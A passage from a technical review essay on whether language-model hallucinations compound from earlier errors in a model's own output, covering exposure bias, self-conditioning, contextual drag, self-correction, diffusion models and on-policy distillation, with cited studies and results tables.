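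The decline isn't inherent to summaries. When Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way, faithfulness dipped in the middle but recovered by the end. Not every model showed the decline either, as the final part of Mistral 7B's summaries was usually about as faithful as the rest.

Yang and colleagues then compared how Llama and Mistral distribute their attention. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the final sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral treated all three about equally. They infer that a model hallucinates more as it attends more to its own text and less to the document. This resembles Wang and Sennrich's explanation of why a translation that begins badly stays bad. But the evidence is a correlation across two models that differ in many other ways, and a model's attention to its own text would do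 harm only if that text were flawed or if it drew attention away from the document.

Splitting the document into pieces, summarising each and merging the results almost removed the late drop. With documents of 7,000 tokens, the gap between the last part and the average of the others shrank from 10 points to 2. But splitting shortens the source, the output and the run of the model's own text at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The experiment also didn't test whether correcting an early mistake improved the ending.

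### Do larger models snowball faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors do propagate and that the problem gets worse as models grow. The main experiments used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a Claude model with web search checked most of the models' claims. Chakrabarti reports that larger models make far fewer errors at the start of their answers, but that their error rate rises by a much larger percentage by the end. On one set of questions, this relative rise is 39 times as large for the biggest model as for the second smallest.

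A relative rise in the error rate can be large simply because the starting rate is low. Applying the rise to the starting rate gives the approximate error rate at the end of an answer. These figures are for LongFact++, a set of requests for long factual answers on many subjects.

| Model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
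| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model is more reliable than the smallest at every point in the answer, and its error rate rises by fewer percentage points than that of the 4B model. At the end of biographies, the error rate is about 99% for the smallest model and 45% for the largest. The difference is much smaller for people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots, where the rates are 92% and 85%. So the claim that bigger models are less reliable is wrong if it means that they err more often.

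Comparing the declines as slopes in log-odds is fairer, because a model that starts with 97% errors has almost no room for its error rate to rise, and log-odds don't have that limit. On LongFact++ the slope rises from 0.40 for the smallest model to 1.00 for the 4B model, then stays near that level, at 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14 for the larger ones. Larger models decline more steeply than the smallest, but most of the difference appears by 4 billion parameters. Exhaustion of known facts could also produce this pattern, because a model that has learned more facts has more accurate claims to put first.

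Chakrabarti provides more direct evidence by comparing what follows a false claim with what follows a true one. The comparison uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim, to reduce the effect of difficult subjects.

| Model | Error rate after a true claim | Error rate after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
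| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The relative risk rises steadily with model size, which Chakrabarti takes to mean that errors compound more strongly in larger models. But the smallest model's relative risk couldn't have exceeded 1.35, because its error rate was 74% after true claims and couldn't be more than 100% after false ones. From 1.7B upwards, the gap between the two error rates is flat in percentage points. The relative risk keeps rising because both rates fall by about the same amount, which increases their ratio.

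A difference of about 20 points is still substantial, and roughly twice what Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The gap between the studies may be partly due to how they allow for difficult subjects. Restricting the sample to mixed answers removes those that are entirely right or entirely wrong, but it still pools answers with one error in ten claims with answers that have nine errors. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this better by subtracting each answer's own average. Neither method allows for difficulty that varies within an answer. If a politician's childhood is harder for a model to describe accurately than her career, its errors will cluster in the paragraph about her childhood even if none of them causes another.

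### Help from a stronger model

Chakrabarti also tried to break the chain. While a model wrote, a larger model from the same family read along and calculated its own probabilities for the next token. For each candidate token $x$, the disagreement between them is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{small}}(x) - \log p_{\text{large}}(x)$$

When the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one underrated, the program briefly replaced the smaller model's probabilities with

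$$q(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{small}}(x)\; e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The term with $\lambda$ makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from that average, and $\nu$ keeps the average unchanged. The method therefore reduces the spread of the disagreement without bringing the two models closer on average.

Across six models from three families, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The smallest improvement was for OLMo-3 7B, where the rate fell from 61% to 39%, and the largest was for Llama 3.2 3B, where it fell from 46% to 12%. Answers stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims. When Chakrabarti increased the spread instead, the Qwen and OLMo models didn't improve, so disturbing the text doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

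These figures are probably too favourable. The Qwen and OLMo results come from only about 20 answers per model, and Chakrabarti picked the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. Chakrabarti describes the reduction as a ceiling that a deployed system could not reach.

In a narrower test, the program acted only on the text between one false claim and the next, and prevented between 21% and 60% of the second false claims. Chakrabarti selected answers in which the second claim was false, so the error rate without intervention was 100% by construction. The result is therefore not direct proof that the first claim leads to the second through the text between them, because writing the second claim again might also have removed some errors. The earlier table shows that Qwen3 8B follows a false claim with a true one about half the time, so a rewrite might have removed about half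 of its errors, unless the selected cases were unusually hard. The intervention removed 33% to 39%. The comparison is more favourable for Qwen3 4B, where a rewrite would be expected to remove about 40% of the errors and the intervention removed 50% to 52%.

Another difficulty is that the larger model knows more, so its answers could leak into the smaller model's text. Chakrabarti argues that keeping the average disagreement fixed prevents this, but individual words can still become more or less likely. Suppose a small model is about to say where someone was born, and the true answer is Lyon. It gives "Lille" a probability of 0.45, "France" 0.45 and "Lyon" 0.10, while the larger model gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Reducing the spread of the disagreement by a quarter, one of the amounts Chakrabarti used, changes the small model's probabilities to 0.40 for "Lille", 0.60 for "France" and almost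 zero for "Lyon".

The small model has become less likely to name the wrong city and more likely to write something vague and true. It hasn't learned that the answer is Lyon, but the larger model's knowledge has steered it away from a guess. The timing of the intervention also carries information, because the program steps in where the larger model is confident and the small one is about to miss something. The guidance may therefore reduce false claims by preventing new guesses about facts the small model lacks, even if its earlier errors had no influence on those guesses. Guidance from a second model with no more knowledge than the first would help to separate this effect from the influence of earlier errors.

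## Whether models recover from errors in their own output

Errors compound badly only if a model can't recover from them. The transformer that He et al. tested returned to normal-looking prose after being given scrambled words, but such prose can still be false. Later experiments put mistakes into the prefixes given to much stronger models and check whether the next answers are right.

### Self-conditioning

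*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If the total is 40 and the word is worth −15, the right reply is 25. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount, even to a wrong total, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn wrong.

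All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the constant error rate that LeCun's formula assumes doesn't fit this task.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. If the earlier replies are all correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the conversation. This drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong replies rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues use the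 term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors when its prefix contains its own earlier errors.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on have been trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they reply. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same whatever the share of errors in their earlier replies, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have this effect, and asking it to check its answers helped only partly. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also noticed that the written reasoning never referred to earlier replies. Deleting old turns from an ordinary model's history also reduced self-conditioning, so much of the benefit may come from not using earlier replies in the reasoning.

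Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't add more than six. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, that result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions.

### Unfamiliar text or a learned expectation

A history full of wrong sums might make a model's later answers worse because the model saw few such histories in training, which would be exposure bias. It could also be that the model saw plenty of error-filled text and learned what usually comes next in it.

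Suppose half the worksheets in a training set come from careful pupils, who get 1% of sums wrong, and half from careless pupils, who get 40% wrong. If the first ten sums on a worksheet are correct, the pupil is almost certainly careful, and a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly gives a 1.3% probability to a mistake in the next sum. If five of the ten are wrong, the pupil is almost certainly careless, and the probability is 40%. Both kinds of worksheet are familiar from training and the predictions are as good as they can be, yet the model gets 40% of the sums wrong when it continues a bad worksheet. As in the self-evidence argument, this happens because the model uses its own mistakes as evidence about the writer.

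If a model's earlier errors cause more errors because they make the text unfamiliar, the effect should shrink as models get better at handling unusual input. If the model has instead learned to expect errors to follow errors, the effect should persist or even grow as models get better at prediction. Sinha and colleagues' results for ordinary models favour the second explanation, because scale removed the effect of length but not the effect of errors. They compare self-conditioning to models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which also improves with scale. The evidence isn't decisive. A conversation in which an assistant gets 100 sums wrong is surely rare in training text too, so unfamiliarity could still play a part.

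When a model makes another mistake after a wrong answer, it often repeats that answer. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) gave seven small open models hard science questions with four options, after a history in which the assistant had already given a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the history had merely confused the models, a third of their wrong answers would have matched the planted one by chance. When the planted answer appeared twice, 45% to 87% of the wrong answers matched it, depending on the model, and when it appeared ten times, 75% to 99% did. The models also became more certain. Repeating the answer looks like a sensible continuation of the pattern, since an assistant that has given the same answer ten times will probably give it again.

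Errors also reduced accuracy by similar amounts whether they appeared to come from the assistant or the user. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's and 39% when the user suggested it. In programming, the drops were 36% and 45%, respectively. Exposure bias doesn't explain why a model would do worse after a user's mistake.

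A model's own text can also be harmless if it is correct. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that showing small programming models their own failed program lowered their scores by 6.1 percentage points compared with letting them start afresh. Showing them two of their own correct programs for other tasks, which added a similar amount of text, did not lower their scores. However, the failed program was for the task at hand, which may have made the models more likely to copy it. The failed program also did not harm the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters.

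The effect occurs even without an error. *Written Once, Read Differently* fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how that answer shifted its reply to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single token. The paper found such shifts in 22 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, across 3,600 question pairs. Removing one pattern of internal activity, the same for every topic, eliminated at least 83% of the effect in each model.

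"Yes" and "No" are both ordinary answers here, so unfamiliar text is a poor explanation. In the main version, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey. A real person's opinions about chess tend to be consistent, so in a good imitation, one answer should influence the next.

### Contextual drag

Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from wrong running totals, but it doesn't protect against every error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, including competition maths, science questions, code and puzzles. The models attempted each problem either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong solutions, which they were told to check first. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each task. Reading them typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, an effect the researchers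 call contextual drag.

The figures below are averages over four sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | From scratch | After one wrong solution | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points. The four sets contain just 60 problems in total, all chosen because the open models solved them some of the time, so the drops would probably be smaller on easier problems.

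Qwen3 models coped with earlier errors in the running-total study but not in this one, probably because the tasks differ. Each turn of the running total is a new sum, and the models ignored the earlier sums in their reasoning. In this study, the wrong solution is an attempt at the same problem, and the prompt includes an instruction to study it.

Cheng and colleagues studied what the models took from the wrong solutions using the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They represented each attempt as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one attempt into another. After reading a wrong attempt, the models wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch, reusing parts of its structure without copying it outright.

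On most tasks, accuracy still dropped substantially when the models were told that the solution was wrong and not to copy it. Neither exposure bias nor the learned expectation easily explains this. A competent solution with one mistake is hardly unusual text, and a reader who knows it is wrong has little reason to expect the next attempt to fail in the same way. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention may predispose a model to reuse patterns from its prefix. When the models had themselves judged the solution to be wrong, Nemotron did at least as well as it did from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy.

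GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also declined gradually as it repeatedly saw its last answer and tried again, with its own errors accumulating over the rounds. By contrast, taking the most common answer from a growing number of independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

### The same error in two places

Self-Correction Bench reports a 64.5% blind spot, in which models correct an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own reply. Strange wording can't explain the gap, because "The answer is 3" is equally odd after "1 + 1" whether it appears in the user's message or the model's reply.

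Exposure bias could still be involved. The example answers that chat models learn from rarely contain corrections, so a reply with a mistake halfway through may be unfamiliar text for them to continue.

Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error to test whether a model that gives such a reply can still find the right answer. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training.

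| Model, without reasoning | Accuracy after its own error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version, without "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

The models could evidently still do the arithmetic. If the error had pushed the network into a state where it computed badly, adding one word would hardly have fixed it. People tend to follow "Wait" with second thoughts, so the word makes a correction the likely continuation. The result therefore favours a learned expectation that an answer won't be retracted. But that expectation and exposure bias both come from the lack of corrections in the training text here.

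Tsui also found that the models represent an error in their own output differently from one in a user's message. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, shifting the internal activity at the error towards what it would be in a user's message made the models correct themselves more often. "Wait" barely changed that activity, so it works in some other way.

Nam and colleagues may have found similar damage from errors in both places because their user proposed the wrong answer and asked for help, which invites agreement. They also used different models and measured accuracy against a prompt with no error, while the blind spot is measured by comparing two prompts that both contain one.

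### Recovery by recomputing

Models sometimes correct a mistake within the same answer, even when no word is added to prompt the correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving a maths problem and stopped them after 100 tokens. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, for instance by moving a decimal point, and the original model continued the solution. In another version, all the models continued openings written by a different model.

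The results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were as follows.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 89% | 87% |
| QwQ 32B | 95% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% | 16% |
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 9% |

DeepSeek R1 recovered almost completely, and on harder competition problems it lost only two points. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K when the opening of their own solution contained an error. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which had no special reasoning training, still solved over 40% of the problems. On one problem, Llama had used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then noticed that the question gave 1.2 and recalculated.

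Unfamiliar text most clearly hurt QwQ, which recovered far more often from its own opening than from another model's. Apparently, it starts checking itself only when the text is in its usual style. But exposure bias predicts trouble with a model's own text, and QwQ recovered more easily from its own. For the other models, the source of the opening changed recovery by less than five points.

A wrong step can also have no effect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in chains of reasoning that had led to a right answer, removed everything after it and had the model continue. For Gemma 2 9B, an AI grader classed 45% of the continuations as bypass, where the model goes on as if the wrong step weren't there, 27% as correction, where it points out the mistake, and 28% as propagation, where it ends up with a wrong answer.

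Human annotators who checked a sample agreed well with the grader on which answers were wrong, but they classified many of the grader's "corrections" as bypasses. So when this model recovered, it usually did so without mentioning the error, and counting words like "wait" would miss most of its recoveries.

| Share of altered chains that ended in a wrong answer | School maths | Multiple-choice knowledge | Hard reasoning puzzles |
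|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 22% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 63% | 66% |
| A 7B model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 5% | 3% | 17% |

The figures for puzzles are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's puzzle outputs, annotators found propagated errors in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The model trained on R1's reasoning propagated fewer errors than the others in most cases, but the comparison is inexact because Jia and Mu kept only that model's longer chains of reasoning.

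The two studies disagree sharply about school maths. Gemma 2 27B almost never recovered from planted errors in Silver and colleagues' test, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B almost always did in Jia and Mu's. Silver and colleagues had a large model choose the error and always put it near the start of the solution. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator by a fixed rule, often late in the solution, and used only problems the model had already solved. In their data, early errors propagated 34% of the time and late ones 23%, a difference far too small to explain the gap between the studies. How often a model recovers evidently depends a great deal on which error the researchers plant.

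Models also often fail to recover from errors that nobody planted. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of the failures detected in their competition maths solutions, compared with 17.8% for ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often than the reasoning models.

A model can have an internal sign of an error and still fail to recover from it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' hidden states to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked, the models rated their confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the internal signal to repair the reasoning,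 but failed.

### Recovery in recall

Llama could correct the overtime rate because the right number was still in the question. A model that has written the wrong birthplace in a biography has no such information to work from. It can recover only if its parameters store the right birthplace and the error doesn't prevent the model from recalling it.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models take back wrong answers when they can produce the correct facts. A model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". The researchers kept such an answer only if the same model contradicted it in a separate conversation, for example when asked where Clinton was born. They then had the model continue its response after the wrong answer.

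| Wrong answers taken back | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a given birthplace and profession | 26% | 11% | 13% |
| Children of a given person | 15% | 3% | 2% |

These small chat models therefore did not retract most of their errors, even though they had the knowledge to reject them. Yang and Jia looked for the reason in the models' internal activity, using a classifier trained on other true and false answers. Right after the models wrote a wrong answer, their activity usually resembled that for a true one. Pushing the activity towards "false" at that point made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including right ones, while pushing it towards "true" almost eliminated retractions.

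Part of the change came from Llama writing longer answers. On the first kind of question, it stopped right after the name 74% of the time without the push towards "false", but almost never with it. Instead, it went on to mention details such as the birthplace, which it could check the answer against. Recall can thus become a little like reasoning if the answer is long enough to include details that can be used to check it.

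A model can't check its output against facts it doesn't have. Self-Correction Bench gives some indication of how common this is. Tsui collected errors that models had made on their own in maths and factual answers, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors, which a model can often recognise, therefore make recovery look easier than it is for many real errors.

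Recovery also depended on what the model knows in the multiple-choice questions that Jia and Mu used. A planted error led Gemma to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts", a subject with many hard-to-remember figures, although the format was identical. But altering a number in long arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, even though those problems contain everything needed to start again. A model recovers if it can reach the right answer without relying on the mistake, which it may fail to do in a difficult calculation and can't do for a fact it never learned.

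### Models that can revise earlier words

If language models hallucinated mainly because they can't change earlier tokens, a model that could change them should hallucinate less. Diffusion language models seem to offer a test. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in whatever order is easiest, and each prediction can use the words both before and after it.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with similar autoregressive ones. Dream-7B started from the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two should have much the same knowledge. LLaDA-8B has about the same size and design as Llama 3 8B.

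| Model | Hallucination rate, short questions | Supported claims in long answers | Accepted a made-up thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 38% | 94% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 93% | 35% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 41% | 73% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 95% | 27% | 87% |

All four models are base models, which helps explain the high rates. The diffusion models did worse on every measure, so a model can hallucinate without writing in strict left-to-right order, though the extra training that turned Qwen into Dream may also have damaged some of its knowledge.

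The comparison is a weaker test of revision than it seems, because the two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, can't change a token once they have accepted it (*Finish First, Perfect Later*, 2025). An early mistake therefore persists, as it does in ordinary generation. Giving Dream more steps improved its long answers, but LLaDA, which mostly filled in its blanks from left to right anyway, hardly changed.

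*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the diffusion model Dimple on image descriptions and found that 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture. The figure was 16.2% when the same model generated its text in an autoregressive style. The paper also concludes that diffusion training adds to hallucination, because Dimple does worse than LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model with the same training data.

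LLaDA2.1, a newer model, can replace words it has already written. Its developers trained it to do this on correct text with random wrong tokens swapped in. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, points out that the model's own mistakes are different, because they are plausible and fit the words around them. LLaDA2.1 therefore has exposure bias even though it was built to correct errors, since the errors it saw in training don't resemble the ones it makes in use.

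Yao proposes turning a suspect token back into a blank. In the sentence "He felt very purple", a smaller version of LLaDA2.1 gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002 but left it in place because no replacement was likely enough ("sad" had 0.12 and "happy" 0.11). Blanking the word lets the model choose again and keeps the wrong word from skewing predictions for neighbouring words in the meantime. Across 12 benchmarks, this generally helped where exact wording mattered. The largest gain was 5.9 points, on a set of Chinese maths problems, where blanking repaired 59% of the cases in which sound reasoning had ended in a garbled answer.

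Those gains fit the idea that a model's own errors hurt its predictions more than missing text does, but they are weak evidence about false claims. LLaDA2.1 writes in blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and can't change a block once it has moved on to the next, so it can replace a wrong word in the current phrase but not a wrong birthplace two sentences back. Guo and Tan left comparing models that revise their output this way with autoregressive ones to future work.

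## What the methods that reduce hallucination reveal about its causes

A method that reduces hallucination is evidence about a cause only if it changes that cause and nothing else. Minimum risk training doesn't meet this standard because it changes both the prefixes a translation model learns from and the penalty for a bad translation. Even a method that changes only one thing can mislead, since it may stop a false claim from appearing without changing what produced it. For example, a model that learns to say it doesn't know a stranger's birthday makes fewer false statements without knowing any more than before.

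Language models train on human prefixes but generate text from their own. If this mismatch, called exposure bias, causes most hallucination, training models on their own prefixes should remove most of it. Errors caused by missing facts or by rewards for guessing should remain after that training and respond to other methods.

### Scheduled sampling

The oldest remedy of this kind is scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed when they described the mismatch in 2015. Before each prediction, the training program flips a weighted coin. With probability $\varepsilon$ it keeps the true previous token in the prefix, and otherwise it substitutes a token that the model has just produced. The model must still predict the true next token. An untrained model's words are close to random, so $\varepsilon$ starts near 1 and falls as training goes on, for example as

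$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

where $i$ counts training steps and $k$ sets the pace. With $k$ = 1,000, the program uses the true token nearly always at first and half the time after about 6,900 steps.

The method raised a caption-writing network's BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6 and helped the team win a captioning contest. Substituting random words from the vocabulary raised the score to 29.2, so 0.4 points of the 1.8-point gain may have come from disturbing the prefix in any way. The method also improved a network that analyses sentence structure, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reduced the mismatch between training and generation or only reduced overfitting.

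Training only on the model's own words reproduces the conditions of use exactly, yet it gave by far the worst captions, with a score of 11.2. Bengio and colleagues thought the network had trouble learning the task that way. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found a deeper reason. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, scheduled sampling doesn't lead to the true distribution. In a text of two tokens, if the model has learned how often each first token occurs, its best prediction of the second is

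$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \varepsilon\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\varepsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution, and $P(x_2)$ is how often the second token occurs regardless of the first. The less often the program keeps the true token, the more the model learns to ignore earlier tokens.

In the example of the 1,000 biographies, suppose the record has "Lille" and the program replaces it with the model's "Lyon". The next detail in the record is still a childhood near the Belgian border, so the model learns that such a childhood sometimes follows "Lyon". With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, it continues "Lyon" with the Rhône 75% of the time and with the border 25%. Only 37.5% of its biographies are then entirely true, compared with 50% under teacher forcing. The second error now depends less on the first, but both are as common as before, so the average number of false claims stays at one per biography.

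Scheduled sampling replaces some words in the training text with the model's own, but still trains the model to predict what followed the original words. DAgger avoids this fault because an expert supplies what should come after the words the learner wrote. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling worked in the captioning contest only because training stopped before the network reached the optimum of the method's training objective.

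He also offered an explanation, unrelated to prefixes, for why networks write strange text. Ordinary training penalises a model for giving too little probability to things people write. A model too limited to match people exactly will therefore cover everything they write, but also give some probability to text nobody would write. A loss that penalised the model for producing text that people are unlikely to write would make it more cautious and less varied. Researchers can't compute that loss against human text because the true probabilities are unknown, but they can when the model is learning from another model.

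### A teacher that grades the student's own text

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student usually trains on text the teacher wrote. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues studied a version that trains the student on its own text, and several developers now use this method.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains the procedure. The student writes an answer. The teacher then reads it and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given the student's token after the same prefix. The penalty for each token is

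$$\log p_{\text{student}}(w_t \mid \text{prefix}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(w_t \mid \text{prefix})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. An update makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, and the student then writes new answers. Like DAgger, and unlike scheduled sampling, this method trains the student on what should follow the words it actually wrote.

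On-policy distillation works well for reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on a maths competition after training on fixed text from a teacher. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4%, using about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning took.

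One of the Lab's examples shows what kind of error the method corrects. The student was given a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, heavily penalized the tokens that began this wrong approach. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

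The same would happen with a false claim built on an earlier one. If the student has written that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the teacher would also go on to put the parliament in Sydney, training doesn't penalize the student for doing so. Training then reduces the second error only by making the first one rarer. It acts directly on later errors only when the teacher would have continued differently, for instance by correcting the mistake or by continuing sensibly after an odd phrase. Later errors of this kind are exposure bias in the strict sense.

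### The same loss with different prefixes

Most comparisons between on-policy training and ordinary fine-tuning change several things at once. The student's own text usually comes with the loss above, called reverse KL, and the teacher's text with forward KL, the loss that ordinary training uses. For one position and a vocabulary of tokens $v$, they are

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

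where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $p_S$ the student's. These are the two directions in Huszár's argument. Two studies from 2026 varied the loss and the source of the prefixes separately, which makes them the cleanest tests of whether a model's own prefixes matter.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, invented facts that no rule could predict. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model could answer questions about it only if it had memorised the entries. The students knew 20 of these tables, and their teacher knew the same 20 and five more. After distillation, Tang and Yang asked the students about the five tables that only the teacher had known.

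| Training prefixes | Loss | New facts recalled by Qwen3-4B | New facts recalled by Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | Reverse KL | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Student's own | Forward KL | 54.1% | 94.1% |
| Teacher's | Forward KL | 54.1% | 93.0% |

With forward KL, it made almost no difference who had written the prefixes, but the choice of loss mattered a lot. The gradients in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) help explain why. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 99.9%, while the teacher gives them 99% and 1%. Forward KL then pushes up the right answer's score about 86 times as hard as reverse KL does. Reverse KL weights each token by how likely the student is to write it, so it only slightly raises the score of an answer the student almost never gives.

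The errors that remained after on-policy training with reverse KL, in which the model trains on its own text, look a good deal like hallucination. On problems that chained seven lookups, Qwen3-4B laid out every step correctly and passed each result to the next, but most of the values it looked up were wrong. In one step, it wrote 0135 where the answer was 8135.

Tang and Yang found that training a student on prefixes from its own attempts did help with a different skill, solving problems with branches, where a model must remember one result while it works out another. With either loss, this training made correct solutions to new kinds of branching problem more probable, and in three of four comparisons it also produced more correct answers.

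A partial repeat of the experiment used 809 real questions about events and facts from 2026, which the student could not have met in its original training. The student answered 11.3% correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, with teacher forcing, produced a teacher that got 84.6% of the same questions right. After on-policy distillation from this teacher, the student got 9.6%. The same procedure with a maths teacher raised the student's score on new competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. Training on its own text therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model facts it lacks. The failure on facts is probably due to reverse KL, the only loss used in this part of the study, so it isn't evidence that training on the model's own prefixes does harm.

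Piskorz and colleagues tested student models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own prefixes and 73% with the teacher's. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with either kind of prefix. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and the student's own prefixes usually worked better. In one forward-KL run, the student learned well even though its own text was largely incoherent for part of the training.

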